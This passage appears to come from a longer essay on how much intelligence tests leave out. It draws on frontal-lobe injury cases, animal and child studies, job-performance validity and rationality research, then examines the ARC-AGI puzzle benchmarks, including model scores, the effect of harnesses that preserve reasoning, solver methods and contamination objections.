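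If solving matrix items takes working memory and visual processing as well as induction, a matrix test draws on at least three of the eight commonly used broad abilities. But the test gives only one score, so a low result doesn't show which of these abilities was weak.

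## Brain injury, animals, children and working life

Carpenter and colleagues could disable part of a program and count the items it then missed. Nobody can do that to a healthy person, so the evidence about how much each ability contributes to intelligence in living minds comes from brain injuries, animals and small children. This evidence is messy because patients are few, no two injuries are alike, and doctors seldom have test results from before the injury.

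### A high IQ and a ruined life

The best-known case is EVR, a man Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985. He was a successful accountant who had surgery at 35 for a tumour pressing on both frontal lobes, which lie behind the forehead. The surgery damaged the lower and inner surfaces of both lobes.

According to Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, EVR went back to work after three months. He then quit to start a building partnership with a former colleague whom their employer had fired, and lost his savings. Several later employers dismissed him for being late and disorganised. His wife left him, and he remarried and divorced again. Some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. He could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant, according to Wu, White and colleagues (2018), in *Executive function in high-functioning autism*.

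Two years after the operation, EVR's verbal IQ on the Wechsler battery was 120, higher than about 91 percent of people. His non-verbal IQ was 108, and his memory score was 140. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the taker must discover by trial and error whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, then find a new rule when the old one stops working. He could discuss the economy, and he gave sensible answers when examiners described other people's dilemmas to him. One evaluation concluded that his problems were emotional and treatable with psychotherapy.

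EVR's case suggests that some component contributes a lot to running a life and almost nothing to a test score. Whether that component counts as part of intelligence depends on the definition. EVR had lost a lot of intelligence if it is the ability to achieve goals in many environments, as Legg and Hutter propose, but little if it is the ability to work out the right answer.

The case doesn't provide a number, and one patient is weak evidence about people in general. Shallice and Cipolotti point out in *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought* that researchers choose single patients for their theoretical interest, so a striking case may be unusual. Loring and Meador describe a patient with the opposite outcome, K.M. The surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of K.M.'s frontal lobes to treat severe epilepsy. K.M.'s IQ went from 83 before the operation to 94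 two months after it, though he took a different version of the test each time. He also became easier to live with, joined the army and managed his money. An old injury had already damaged the tissue that Penfield removed, and seizures starting there had probably been disrupting the rest of the brain.

*Hebb and Cattell* recounts that Hebb and Penfield doubted that existing tests could detect the loss from frontal-lobe damage, so they did not conclude from K.M.'s scores that the frontal lobes are unimportant. They suggested studying how patients learn in social situations and organise their affairs.

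Later researchers did this with groups of patients who had damage to roughly the same area as EVR. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews the results. In one experiment, patients searching for an apartment took longer than healthy people and found fewer workable options. In another, patients struggled to produce a realistic plan for saving money. EVR's difficulties were therefore not unique to him, although few patients in these groups had a decline as well documented as his.

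### Errands that nobody prompts

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) reproduced this kind of failure in tasks lasting less than half an hour. They tested three people with traumatic injuries to the front of the brain. In one task, the patients had 15 minutes to divide among six simple activities. They could switch whenever they liked but had to follow a few rules about order and time. In the other, they had to run a list of errands on a shopping street while following a set of rules.

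All three patients had severe difficulty, typically because they spent too long on one activity. Yet all three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a range of tests meant to detect frontal damage. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as causes. They argued that the patients formed an intention, such as moving on after a few minutes, but failed to recall it later when nothing in front of them prompted it.

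A matrix test rarely calls for this ability, because the examiner supplies the goal, the next item is always on the page, and each problem takes a minute or two. *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* makes the same point about standardised tests in general, which seldom let people organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes. Three patients are enough to show that this gap in coverage share exists, but too few to show how common or how large the loss is.

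### Which intelligence test?

Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995), in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, found that frontal patients with superior IQs on the Wechsler battery scored 20 to 60 points lower on fluid intelligence. This gives reason to doubt that EVR and the errand patients kept their intelligence and lost only something else, which is the simplest reading of their cases.

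Wechsler scores depend partly on vocabulary and general knowledge, which people acquire before a brain injury and often keep after it. Duncan and colleagues measured fluid reasoning with Cattell's Culture Fair test, which consists of series, odd-one-out problems, matrices and problems about the relative position of shapes. A patient with a Wechsler IQ of 130 who scored 40 points lower on the Culture Fair test would have a score of 90, which is below average.

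EVR's reported IQs came from the Wechsler battery. If he had lost much of his fluid reasoning, a pattern test would have detected a loss that a broader battery missed. His case would then be evidence that pattern tests measure more of intelligence than vocabulary tests do, and would no longer show that all the tests miss something large. We can't tell from the Wechsler scores which account is right.

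Duncan and colleagues' finding also rests on very few people. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, note that the gap appeared in three patients with frontal damage and was absent in five with damage elsewhere. In their own, much larger study, they gave 12 items from Raven's Advanced test to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and to 165 healthy people of similar age, education and estimated earlier IQ.

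| Group | Items correct out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Healthy people | 8.7 |
| Damage outside the frontal lobes | 8.1 |
| Left frontal damage | 7.7 |
| Right frontal damage | 6.5 |

After adjustment for age and earlier IQ, only the frontal groups did reliably worse than healthy people. Patients varied a good deal, and only 43 percent of those with right frontal damage scored far below the healthy group. Cipolotti and colleagues excluded anyone with serious perception or language problems. This made sense for a study of reasoning, but it means the table doesn't show how much perception and language contribute to a matrix score.

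Tranel, Manzel and Anderson (2008) had earlier found no frontal effect. In *Is the prefrontal cortex important for fluid intelligence?*, they compared 80 patients with prefrontal damage and 80 with damage elsewhere on the matrix items of the Wechsler battery, and the two groups' scores were indistinguishable. They suggested that either the frontal lobes have no special role in fluid reasoning or those matrix items lack construct validity as a measure of it. The later result on Raven's makes the second explanation more likely. Researchers still disagree about which regions matter. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues, in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, tie the loss to specific areas of the frontal and parietal lobes, whereas Cipolotti and colleagues found that damage to this network made no difference to scores.

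### What remains after fluid reasoning

If Duncan and colleagues are right, fluid reasoning might explain all of these patients' difficulties. In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Roca, Parr and colleagues tested this by comparing patients with healthy people after adjusting for Culture Fair scores. In their first experiment, 44 frontal patients averaged 91 on that test and 33 healthy people averaged 104, although the patients' estimated IQ before injury was about the same as the healthy group's. A second experiment used a wider range of tasks with 21 patients and 25 healthy people.

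One of these was the Hotel task, which is modelled on the six-activity task of Shallice and Burgess. Participants have 15 minutes to try five hotel jobs, such as sorting coins and proofreading, but not enough time to finish any of them. The ideal is to spend three minutes on each job, and the score is the total number of seconds by which a person departs from that.

| Task | Patients | Healthy people | Gap after adjusting for fluid reasoning |
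|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | Gone |
| Naming words by first letter (words in three minutes) | 34 | 42 | No longer statistically clear |
| Card gambling (safe choices minus risky ones) | −1 | 14 | No longer statistically clear |
| Hotel task (seconds from ideal) | 585 | 319 | Remains |
| Spotting social blunders in stories (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | Remains |
| Explaining proverbs (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | Remains |

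Fluid reasoning therefore accounts for the patients' trouble with card sorting, a standard test of frontal function, but not for their trouble dividing up their own time or noticing that someone has said something hurtful. In such small groups, a remaining gap can also fail to reach statistical significance. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that another set of frontal patients still named fewer words than healthy people after a similar adjustment for fluid reasoning. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* also describes a deficit in understanding other people's thoughts that fluid reasoning didn't explain, but its 36 patients did as well as healthy people on the multitasking test.

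Smith, Pinasco and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (2022), with 32 patients who had damage in various parts of the brain and 30 healthy people. They used a shorter version of the Hotel task, a set of decisions about lifelike stories, and a test of switching tasks after a long run of the same one. The patients did worse on all three, and the differences remained after adjusting for Culture Fair scores.

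Their figures suggest that fluid reasoning explains roughly a quarter of the gap between patients and healthy people on the Hotel task. Patients were 335 seconds from the ideal and healthy people 158, a gap of 177. Within each group, each extra point on the Culture Fair was associated with being about 3.8 seconds closer to the ideal. The patients scored 11 points lower, which accounts for about 42 seconds of the gap. Measurement error in the IQ scores makes this an underestimate, but even doubling it would leave more than half of the gap unexplained. The estimate covers only the effect of injury on one task, so it doesn't directly show how much fluid reasoning contributes to intelligence as a whole.

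Smith and colleagues also looked for a single ability behind the unexplained part. Of 20 correlations between their measures, only one was statistically clear, and the patients who did worst had damage in scattered places. They concluded that lifelike tasks are sensitive to brain damage because they combine many processes, any of which can fail. Short tasks that people do once give noisy scores, which would also weaken the correlations, so a common ability may still exist, and Roca and colleagues had found slight signs of one. Still, these results give little support to one large missing component, and fit better with many components that each matter in some situations.

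In Duncan's account, as *Binet's Error* describes it, goals connect fluid reasoning to conduct. He designed a task with a few simple instructions, such as reading out only the letters on the right-hand side of a screen and changing sides at a signal. People can understand and remember the instructions and still not follow them, which he calls goal neglect. If the same mechanism keeps track of goals in a matrix item, as Carpenter and colleagues proposed, a matrix score reflects part of what EVR needed, but the Hotel results suggest it is the smaller part.

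### Pigeons that read slides

Brain injury can leave a person's pattern recognition intact while impairing other abilities. Some animals may have perceptual recognition but little of the rest of general intelligence. In 1964 Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to peck when a photograph contained a person, and the birds also did so with photographs they had never seen.

Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) trained pigeons on images of human breast tissue, rewarding them with food for telling benign samples from cancerous ones. Accuracy rose from chance (50 percent) to about 85 percent in roughly two weeks. The birds did nearly as well on new slides, and pooling the answers of four birds raised accuracy to 99 percent. They also learned to detect small calcium deposits in mammograms. But when they had to judge whether a mass in a mammogram was suspicious, which human experts also find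 hard, the pigeons memorised the training images and failed on new ones.

A pigeon can therefore match a trained person on one kind of perceptual recognition without knowing what a tumour is, explaining the diagnosis or deciding what to do next. This is strong evidence that perceptual recognition isn't sufficient for general intelligence. We can learn little from it about how much general intelligence depends on perceptual recognition, because a doctor who couldn't tell the slides apart would also fail at diagnosis. It isn't evidence about rule induction either, because the birds were rewarded many times for correct answers, whereas a rule-induction test might show three rows of figures and allow one attempt. The numbers are sound for what they measure, although they come from a handful of birds.

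### Apes and two-year-olds

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. One part tested how they dealt with the physical world and included following a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. The other part tested how they dealt with the social world and included learning a solution by watching someone, following a gaze and understanding what a person was trying to do.

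| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks (percent correct) | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social tasks (percent correct) | 74 | about 35 | about 35 |

The widest gap was in social learning. Most children copied a demonstration of how to get something out of a tube, while nearly all the apes ignored it and tried their own methods. Herrmann and colleagues argue that people evolved special skills for learning from others, and that children use these skills to acquire everything else, including better physical reasoning.

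If they are right, learning from others has a very large contribution share in adult intelligence, since a person who had never learned from anyone would have no words, no arithmetic and probably little idea of what a test is. Its variance share could still be small, because nearly every healthy person can learn from others well enough to learn a language and follow a test's instructions.

De Waal, Boesch and colleagues criticized the comparison in 2008 because the children dealt with members of their own species, often with a parent in the room, while the apes dealt with humans. That could account for some of the social gap, and it would have less effect on the physical tasks. The comparison also sets children at the start of their development against apes that included adults, so equal physical scores at two and a half don't mean that the species are equally capable as adults. Humans and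 apes differ in many ways at once, so the gap can't show how much of human ability comes from social learning and how much from language, memory or a longer childhood.

Herrmann and colleagues later examined differences between individuals in the same data. Physical and social skills formed separate factors among the children but not among the chimpanzees. Small children therefore differ measurably in social skill, and a battery that tested only physical skills would miss some of that variation.

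### Predicting who does well at work

Working adults all have the common human abilities to some degree, so job performance can show only how much of the variation between people an ability accounts for. Employers have used cognitive tests for a century, and psychologists have combined hundreds of studies of how well scores predict supervisors' ratings. In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation at .51, which would mean test scores account for 26 percent of the variance in performance. Most textbooks repeated their estimate for two decades.

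The raw correlations are much lower, and the difference comes from two corrections. Suppose that test scores and ratings correlate at .24 among a firm's employees. Supervisors rating the same worker often disagree, so ratings have a reliability of only about .6. Dividing .24 by the square root of .6 corrects for this and gives .31. The firm may also have turned away applicants with low scores, which makes employees' scores more alike than applicants' scores and weakens the correlation, an effect called range restriction. If employees' scores are two-thirds as spread out as applicants' scores, the standard formula raises .31 to .44.

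Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, accepted the correction for unreliable ratings but objected to how earlier researchers had corrected for range restriction. Most of the studies had tested people already in the job, whom firms had usually hired on other grounds, so their scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores. Without the excess correction, the estimate fell from .51 to .31, or about 10 percent of the variance. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, had a higher estimate of .42.

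The researchers Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that interviews and other hiring methods also favour people with high test scores, so existing employees' scores can vary much less than Sackett and colleagues assume. Sackett's group answered that researchers should correct for this reduced variation only where they have a credible estimate of it. The true correlation for the older studies probably lies between .31 and .51, and nobody can determine it without knowing who applied for those jobs. In 2024 Sackett and other colleagues analysed 113 studies from this century, covering about 40,000 workers, and found a corrected correlation of .22, which means test scores explained about 5 percent of the variance in job performance. They suggested that work has changed, for instance by relying more on teams.

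The other 74, 90 or 95 percent of the variation in job performance includes the effects of effort, health, honesty, luck, experience and how well someone gets on with their boss, so it would be wrong to treat it as unmeasured intelligence. These figures also come from broad cognitive tests, and a matrix test by itself would probably predict performance no better. A low correlation with job performance is therefore good evidence that test scores are a modest guide to who will do well at work, but weak evidence that the tests miss parts of intelligence.

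### Rational thinking

Keith Stanovich, a Canadian psychologist, argues more directly that intelligence tests leave out a mental ability. In his view, they measure how well people can reason when told to, but not whether people notice when they need to reason, weigh evidence that counts against their own side, or avoid well-known errors of judgment such as base-rate neglect. He coined "dysrationalia" for thinking badly despite a good IQ.

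Stanovich's early evidence included a 2008 study with West, which found that several individual biases, including the tendency to judge arguments in favour of one's own opinion, had almost no relation to students' SAT scores. The students all attended universities that select on such scores, so range restriction applies here too. A single question is also a noisy measure of a bias.

Stanovich, West and Toplak later built a full battery of rationality tests, presented in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016). Its total score correlated with cognitive ability at about .70, so the two shared roughly half of their variance. The psychologist Stuart Ritchie, reviewing the book, took this as a sign that the battery largely measured intelligence. Alexander Burgoyne's team gave 331 people several tests of rationality and several of intelligence. The factor common to the rationality tests correlated at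 .54 with the factor common to the intelligence tests, which means they shared 29 percent of their variance.

The same happened with object recognition, where correlations were low for single tests and rose to around .7 for combined scores. The later figures are more trustworthy, though some of the rationality battery's overlap with intelligence tests comes from its items on probability and numerical reasoning, which resemble those on ability tests. On these figures, intelligence tests miss between half and 70 percent of the differences between people in rational thinking, less any part due to measurement error in the battery.

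The battery also measures only what people say they would conclude or choose, and EVR could answer questions like that. He might well have earned a good score on a test of rational thinking during the years when he lost his savings, his jobs and two marriages.

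## The ARC-AGI puzzle tests

Someone like EVR, who passes a test and then fails at ordinary life, can show what the test misses. Researchers who study machines can instead design tasks that people manage and the best machines don't. François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, have done this three times with the ARC-AGI puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

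The ARC-AGI series works like a repeated experiment. Its designers guess at an ability that machines lack, build a test of it, wait until machines pass, and then look for something machines still can't do. A machine that passes one version should already do well on the next if pattern recognition is most of intelligence, but it may score near zero if pattern recognition is a small part.

### Coloured grids

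Versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI use the before-and-after grid puzzles that Ahn and colleagues gave to people. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a version 1 puzzle with a green line, a red line and some walls. The hidden rule is to extend the green line until it meets the red one, turning whenever it hits a wall.

Each puzzle has its own rule, and the designers also limit what a solver needs to know. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) restricts the puzzles to ideas that people share without schooling, such as counting, symmetry, connectedness, and the persistence of objects. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world.

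Two people tried the private version 1 puzzles and scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 contest. Chollet published the first version in 2019, but no machine came close to those scores until 2024, when OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.5 percent.

For version 2, released in 2025, the designers removed puzzles that a program could solve by brute force (trying huge numbers of simple rules), and they usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. For example, each grid might have a key along its top edge that pairs numbers of holes with colours, and below it several grey shapes with holes in them. The solver has to repaint each shape in the colour the key gives for its number of holes, and delete any shape whose number is missing from the key. Each example has a different key, so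 a solver who concludes that one hole means blue will get the new grid wrong.

The top AI models scored below 5 percent on the new puzzles when ARC Prize published its *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* in May 2025. People had solved every puzzle, partly because of how ARC Prize chose them. It gave each puzzle to between two and ten members of the public and kept only the puzzles that at least two people solved, so a puzzle that eight out of ten people got wrong could stay in the test. An individual would therefore usually score below the 100 percent that the testers achieved as a group.

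Machines then improved quickly on version 2. The foundation's annual contest requires programs to run offline on limited hardware. Its winning score rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026 (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The large commercial models, which face no such limits, had reached similar scores some months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2 percent in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November.

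### Games without instructions

Version 3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces grid puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player what the buttons do or how to win. In one game, cd82, one button rotates a container, another pours paint from it, and the top left corner of the screen shows a small picture. The player has to discover that the aim is to copy the picture by turning the container the right way before pouring.

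The foundation says the games test four components of the ability to act in an unfamiliar setting. The paint game needs all of them.

| Component | What the player has to do | In the paint game |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Get information by acting, since nobody supplies it | Press each button and watch what happens |
| Modelling | Turn observations into rules that predict what will happen next | Learn that the container's position decides which side receives paint |
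| Goal-setting | Work out what to aim for when rewards are rare | Guess that the picture in the corner is the target |
| Planning and execution | Find a route to the goal and correct it along the way | Choose the order of turns and dips |

Version 3 resembles the errands that Shallice and Burgess gave their patients more closely than a matrix test does, because players have to find the goal and the information themselves. It is still less demanding than the errands in one respect, because the game stays on the screen as a constant prompt.

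The score depends on how many actions a player takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the foundation divides the number of actions a person needed for a level by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the AI gets (10 ÷ 100)², or 1 percent, instead of 10 percent. Squaring lowers the scores of solvers that try everything until something works. An AI gets no bonus for beating the person, and later levels count for more. Only moves that change the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

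The person in this formula is the second-best of ten first-time players. Someone who finishes a level in 15 actions where that player needs 10 scores 44 percent. An average newcomer would therefore score well below 100 percent, although people can solve all the games.

The foundation also planned to stop an AI once it had taken five times as many actions as the person. Under that limit, an AI that finishes a level scores at least (1 ÷ 5)², or 4 percent, on it. A total below 1 percent therefore means a model left nearly every level unfinished.

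### From under 1 percent to 100

All the leading models scored below 1 percent at first. The highest score in March 2026 was 0.37 percent, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. To find out why the scores were so low, the foundation examined 160 games that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 played that spring, along with the reasoning the models wrote as they played.

According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models' most common error was to notice what individual actions did but not put the observations together. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth step that one action rotates the container, and by its sixth that another pours paint. It never worked out that it had to rotate the container before pouring to copy the picture. The models also mistook the new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and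 Pong. GPT-5.5 decided that a game about combining keys might be Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted its moves on that theory.

Diau argues that intelligence is mostly matching new cases to stored patterns. The models that made these mistakes were matching patterns, but badly. They built a whole theory of the game from a loose resemblance on the screen, and nothing made them drop it. A person who knew Breakout could have the same first thought and abandon it after two moves. The mistakes fit the view that stored patterns need something to check and organise them, but they don't show whether a better store of patterns would have worked as well.

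Scores then rose within months. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent later that month. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra, wrote its own equations for reflections and solved five games no model had solved before. In September, GPT-6 Astra wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand to track the position and plan moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

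The scores below are percentages. The foundation compares companies on equal terms using a standard harness, software that limits the information a model can carry between moves. The scores in the last column come from software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37 | |
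| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

In July the newsletter writer Alberto extended the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and predicted that models would saturate version 3 by the end of the year. Models did so in September with their reasoning preserved, but the best score on the standard harness was still 81.2 percent in the December results.

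A high score on version 2 did not guarantee a high score on version 3. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by date, GPT-5.6 has 92.5 percent on version 2 and 7.8 percent on version 3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, has 81.7 and 2.6 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 83.9 and 72.4 percent. The last two models are almost equally good at the grid puzzles of version 2 but about 70 points apart on the games of version 3. The software around the models may explain part of that difference, but the gap is what one would expect if grid puzzles test only some of the abilities that the games need.

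### What the harness supplied

A language model playing one of these games receives the current screen, writes out its reasoning and chooses a move. The harness determines how much of that reasoning the model can use on later moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the standard harness as one in which a model carries forward only the notes it has chosen to keep. A provider adapter instead preserves the reasoning itself, condensing older parts when a game runs long.

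The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra on both harnesses at several reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (percent) | Provider adapter (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

This comes close to directly measuring the share of the score that memory contributes, because the model and the games stay the same and only the model's memory changes. Without the preserved reasoning, the model lost 36 percent of its score at maximum effort and 61 percent at medium effort. In the table of scores by model, the loss was 17 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 30 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 49 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 80 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

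Memory therefore doesn't account for a fixed share of performance. In the toy case where performance equals A times B, halving B halves performance whatever A is. But on these puzzles, more thinking before each move partly makes up for lost memory, probably because the model can work out again what it has forgotten. The costs fit that explanation. On the standard harness, the medium-effort run cost about $48,000 and the maximum-effort run about $26,000, because the model took fewer actions when it thought harder.

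Squaring makes the loss look larger than a plain count of actions would. If GPT-6 Astra had been equally efficient on every level, a score of 62.7 percent would mean that it took about 26 percent more actions than the human baseline, which most people would call competent play.

The low scores of early 2026 were partly due to models not keeping their earlier reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, but 38.3 percent when OpenAI ran it with its reasoning preserved, so the lower score understated its ability to explore, build a model, set goals and plan. About two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent, also with its reasoning preserved. Since both models had this memory, most of the rise from 38.3 percent must have come from the model itself.

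This kind of memory explains little of the variation among healthy adults, because they all have it. Its importance showed on version 3 because the harness deprived the machines of most of it. This supports the view that standard tests leave out components of intelligence that everyone has, though the missing component here was a familiar one, and engineers supplied it with ordinary software.

Researchers disagree about which column of scores measures the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argues that benchmarks always measure a model together with the technical setup around it. The foundation replies that scores are comparable only if every company's model runs in the same way. The two also disputed whether the foundation had run OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available to Claude. If it had, the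 interface caused part of the July gap between 7.8 and 30.2 percent.

The foundation has good reason to distrust harnesses in general. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game for which people had built a special harness, and 0 percent on an unfamiliar game. Those people had supplied the strategy, so the 97.1 percent was a poor measure of the model's own ability. A provider adapter, by contrast, contains no information about any game and only gives the model back its own earlier reasoning. The score with reasoning preserved is the better guide to what a system can do, though the standard score is more useful for comparing companies.

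### How the solvers work

ARC Prize called 2025 the year of the refinement loop. In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples, uses the errors to improve it, and repeats. For the puzzle with the green line, a first proposal might be to extend the line straight ahead. The system runs this rule on the example grids, finds that the line should turn at a wall, and adds a turn. This works because the examples include their answers, and a wrong rule usually fails to reproduce at least one of them.

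Putting a loop around a model can raise its score substantially. When the company Poetiq did this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the model's score on version 2 rose from 31 to 54 percent, and the cost per puzzle rose from less than a dollar to about $31. The loop resembles the goal monitor in BETTERAVEN, and in both cases managing the search produced a large part of the score.

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* describes CompressARC, a program that applies the argument from compression. Without training on other puzzles or any text, it looks for the shortest description of all the grids in a single puzzle, including the missing one, and takes its answer from that description. It solved 20 percent of the version 1 evaluation puzzles. Neural networks trained only on ARC puzzles had reached 40.3 percent. Compression alone can therefore solve some rule-induction problems, but on this evidence only a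 minority.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) presents AlexNot, a program with no neural network. AlexNot writes small programs that turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids. It uses pattern matching to decide where to look for these programs, search to find them and compression to judge them.

Compression means preferring a candidate that is short and makes few errors. In the puzzle with the green line, a candidate that listed the colour of every cell in every example answer would make no errors, but it would be very long and useless for a new grid. "Extend the line straight ahead" is short but wrong in places. "Extend the line and turn at walls" is nearly as short and makes no errors, so it is the preferred candidate.

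AlexNot's search works like evolution. It maintains many candidate programs, changes them, and keeps those that compress the examples best. The number of possible programs is enormous, so hand-written pattern-matchers, based on the same core knowledge as the puzzles, suggest promising ones. Case and Danger call this part intuition.

AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public version 2 puzzles (13.33 percent), using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing time on each. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 contest. The combined system scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard, compared with NVARC's winning score of 24.03 percent. Those two scores probably come from different sets of puzzles, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the result suggests that the two methods solve partly different puzzles.

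In AlexNot, pattern recognition only guides the search, while other parts of the program carry it out and check the results. The evidence that general intelligence works this way is thin, since the program left 87 percent of the puzzles unsolved and its designers chose its three parts in advance. The models that now lead on all three versions of ARC-AGI have no such division. They propose, check and revise answers in a single stream of written reasoning, and nobody has yet determined how much of that is pattern recognition and how much is search.

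ARC Prize reported in mid-2026 that hand-made tools had lowered the score of the team that won its first interim prize for version 3. Giving models a better memory has been more successful. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and co-authors won the 2026 prize for the best paper with a method that records everything a model has seen and done in a game and lets the model search the record with code.

### Objections to the tests

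An obvious objection to the ARC puzzles is that their material is narrow. Every item consists of coloured cells, so the series doesn't test language, hearing, knowledge or the understanding of other people. Herrmann and colleagues found the largest gap between small children and apes in social learning, which no ARC puzzle tests. Of the eight broad abilities that psychologists commonly distinguish, the puzzles mainly test fluid reasoning, with some visual processing and working memory.

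ARC Prize says in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that it deliberately removed everything but abstract reasoning from the games, and that they place the same demands on a player as real tasks do, including novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. The foundation is defending the series as a test of a component that many tasks need, while conceding that it covers only a small share of general intelligence. Whether that component matters as much as the foundation believes depends on how well scores predict success at real tasks.

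The puzzles are also less visual for a language model, which usually receives a grid as rows of numbers, while a person sees shapes at a glance. Some of the early difficulty may therefore have come from perception. The Duke test is evidence against this explanation for version 3, because a model that scored 97.1 percent on a game could evidently read the screen.

Another objection is that developers train their models on this type of puzzle. Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, and under that definition a score can't be interpreted without knowing how much practice the model has had, which nobody outside the companies knows. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a version 2 puzzle, correctly named the colours that ARC assigns to each number, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model must have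 seen many such puzzles in training.

A model can also score well on version 1 through practice alone. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that engineers trained only on ARC puzzles. Training it and producing its answers took a little over four hours on one chip. It solved about 76 percent of the public puzzles in version 1 and about 17 percent in version 2. The network can't hold a conversation or write a program, so a model can reach that version 1 score with almost no other ability. The drop on version 2 suggests that practice with the format helps much less when a puzzle combines several rules.

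The foundation's main defence against contamination is to report record scores only on puzzles it hasn't published, so a model can't have memorised the answers. A model could still have practised with the format, or with thousands of similar rules that other people or machines have written. On version 3, a similar kind of familiarity was a handicap at first, when models mistook unrelated games for Tetris or Breakout.

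Wordless puzzles in a different format would be a better check. The video game *The Witness* (2016) has hundreds, in which players draw lines through grids and have to work out what each symbol requires. A model that had learned to infer rules in general should do about as well on puzzles of this kind as on ARC, while one that had mainly learned the ARC format should do much worse. The puzzles would have to be new, because players have published solutions to the originals.

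### A large remainder or a moving target

Machines reached high scores faster on each new version. They needed five years to reach 87.5 percent on version 1. On version 2, the best models took 13 months to go from under 5 percent in May 2025 to 89.2 percent by June 2026. On version 3, they went from under 1 percent in March 2026 to 99.9 percent in September with reasoning preserved.

The quickening pace could mean that each new test covers less unfamiliar ground, so that not much is left to find, or that people now put much more work into the tests. We can't tell which from the speed alone. ARC Prize had entries from 1,455 teams in 2025, and the two contests in 2026 drew 8,466. Companies had also spent far more on training models to reason by then, so the same missing ability might have taken five years to add in 2019 and six months in 2026.

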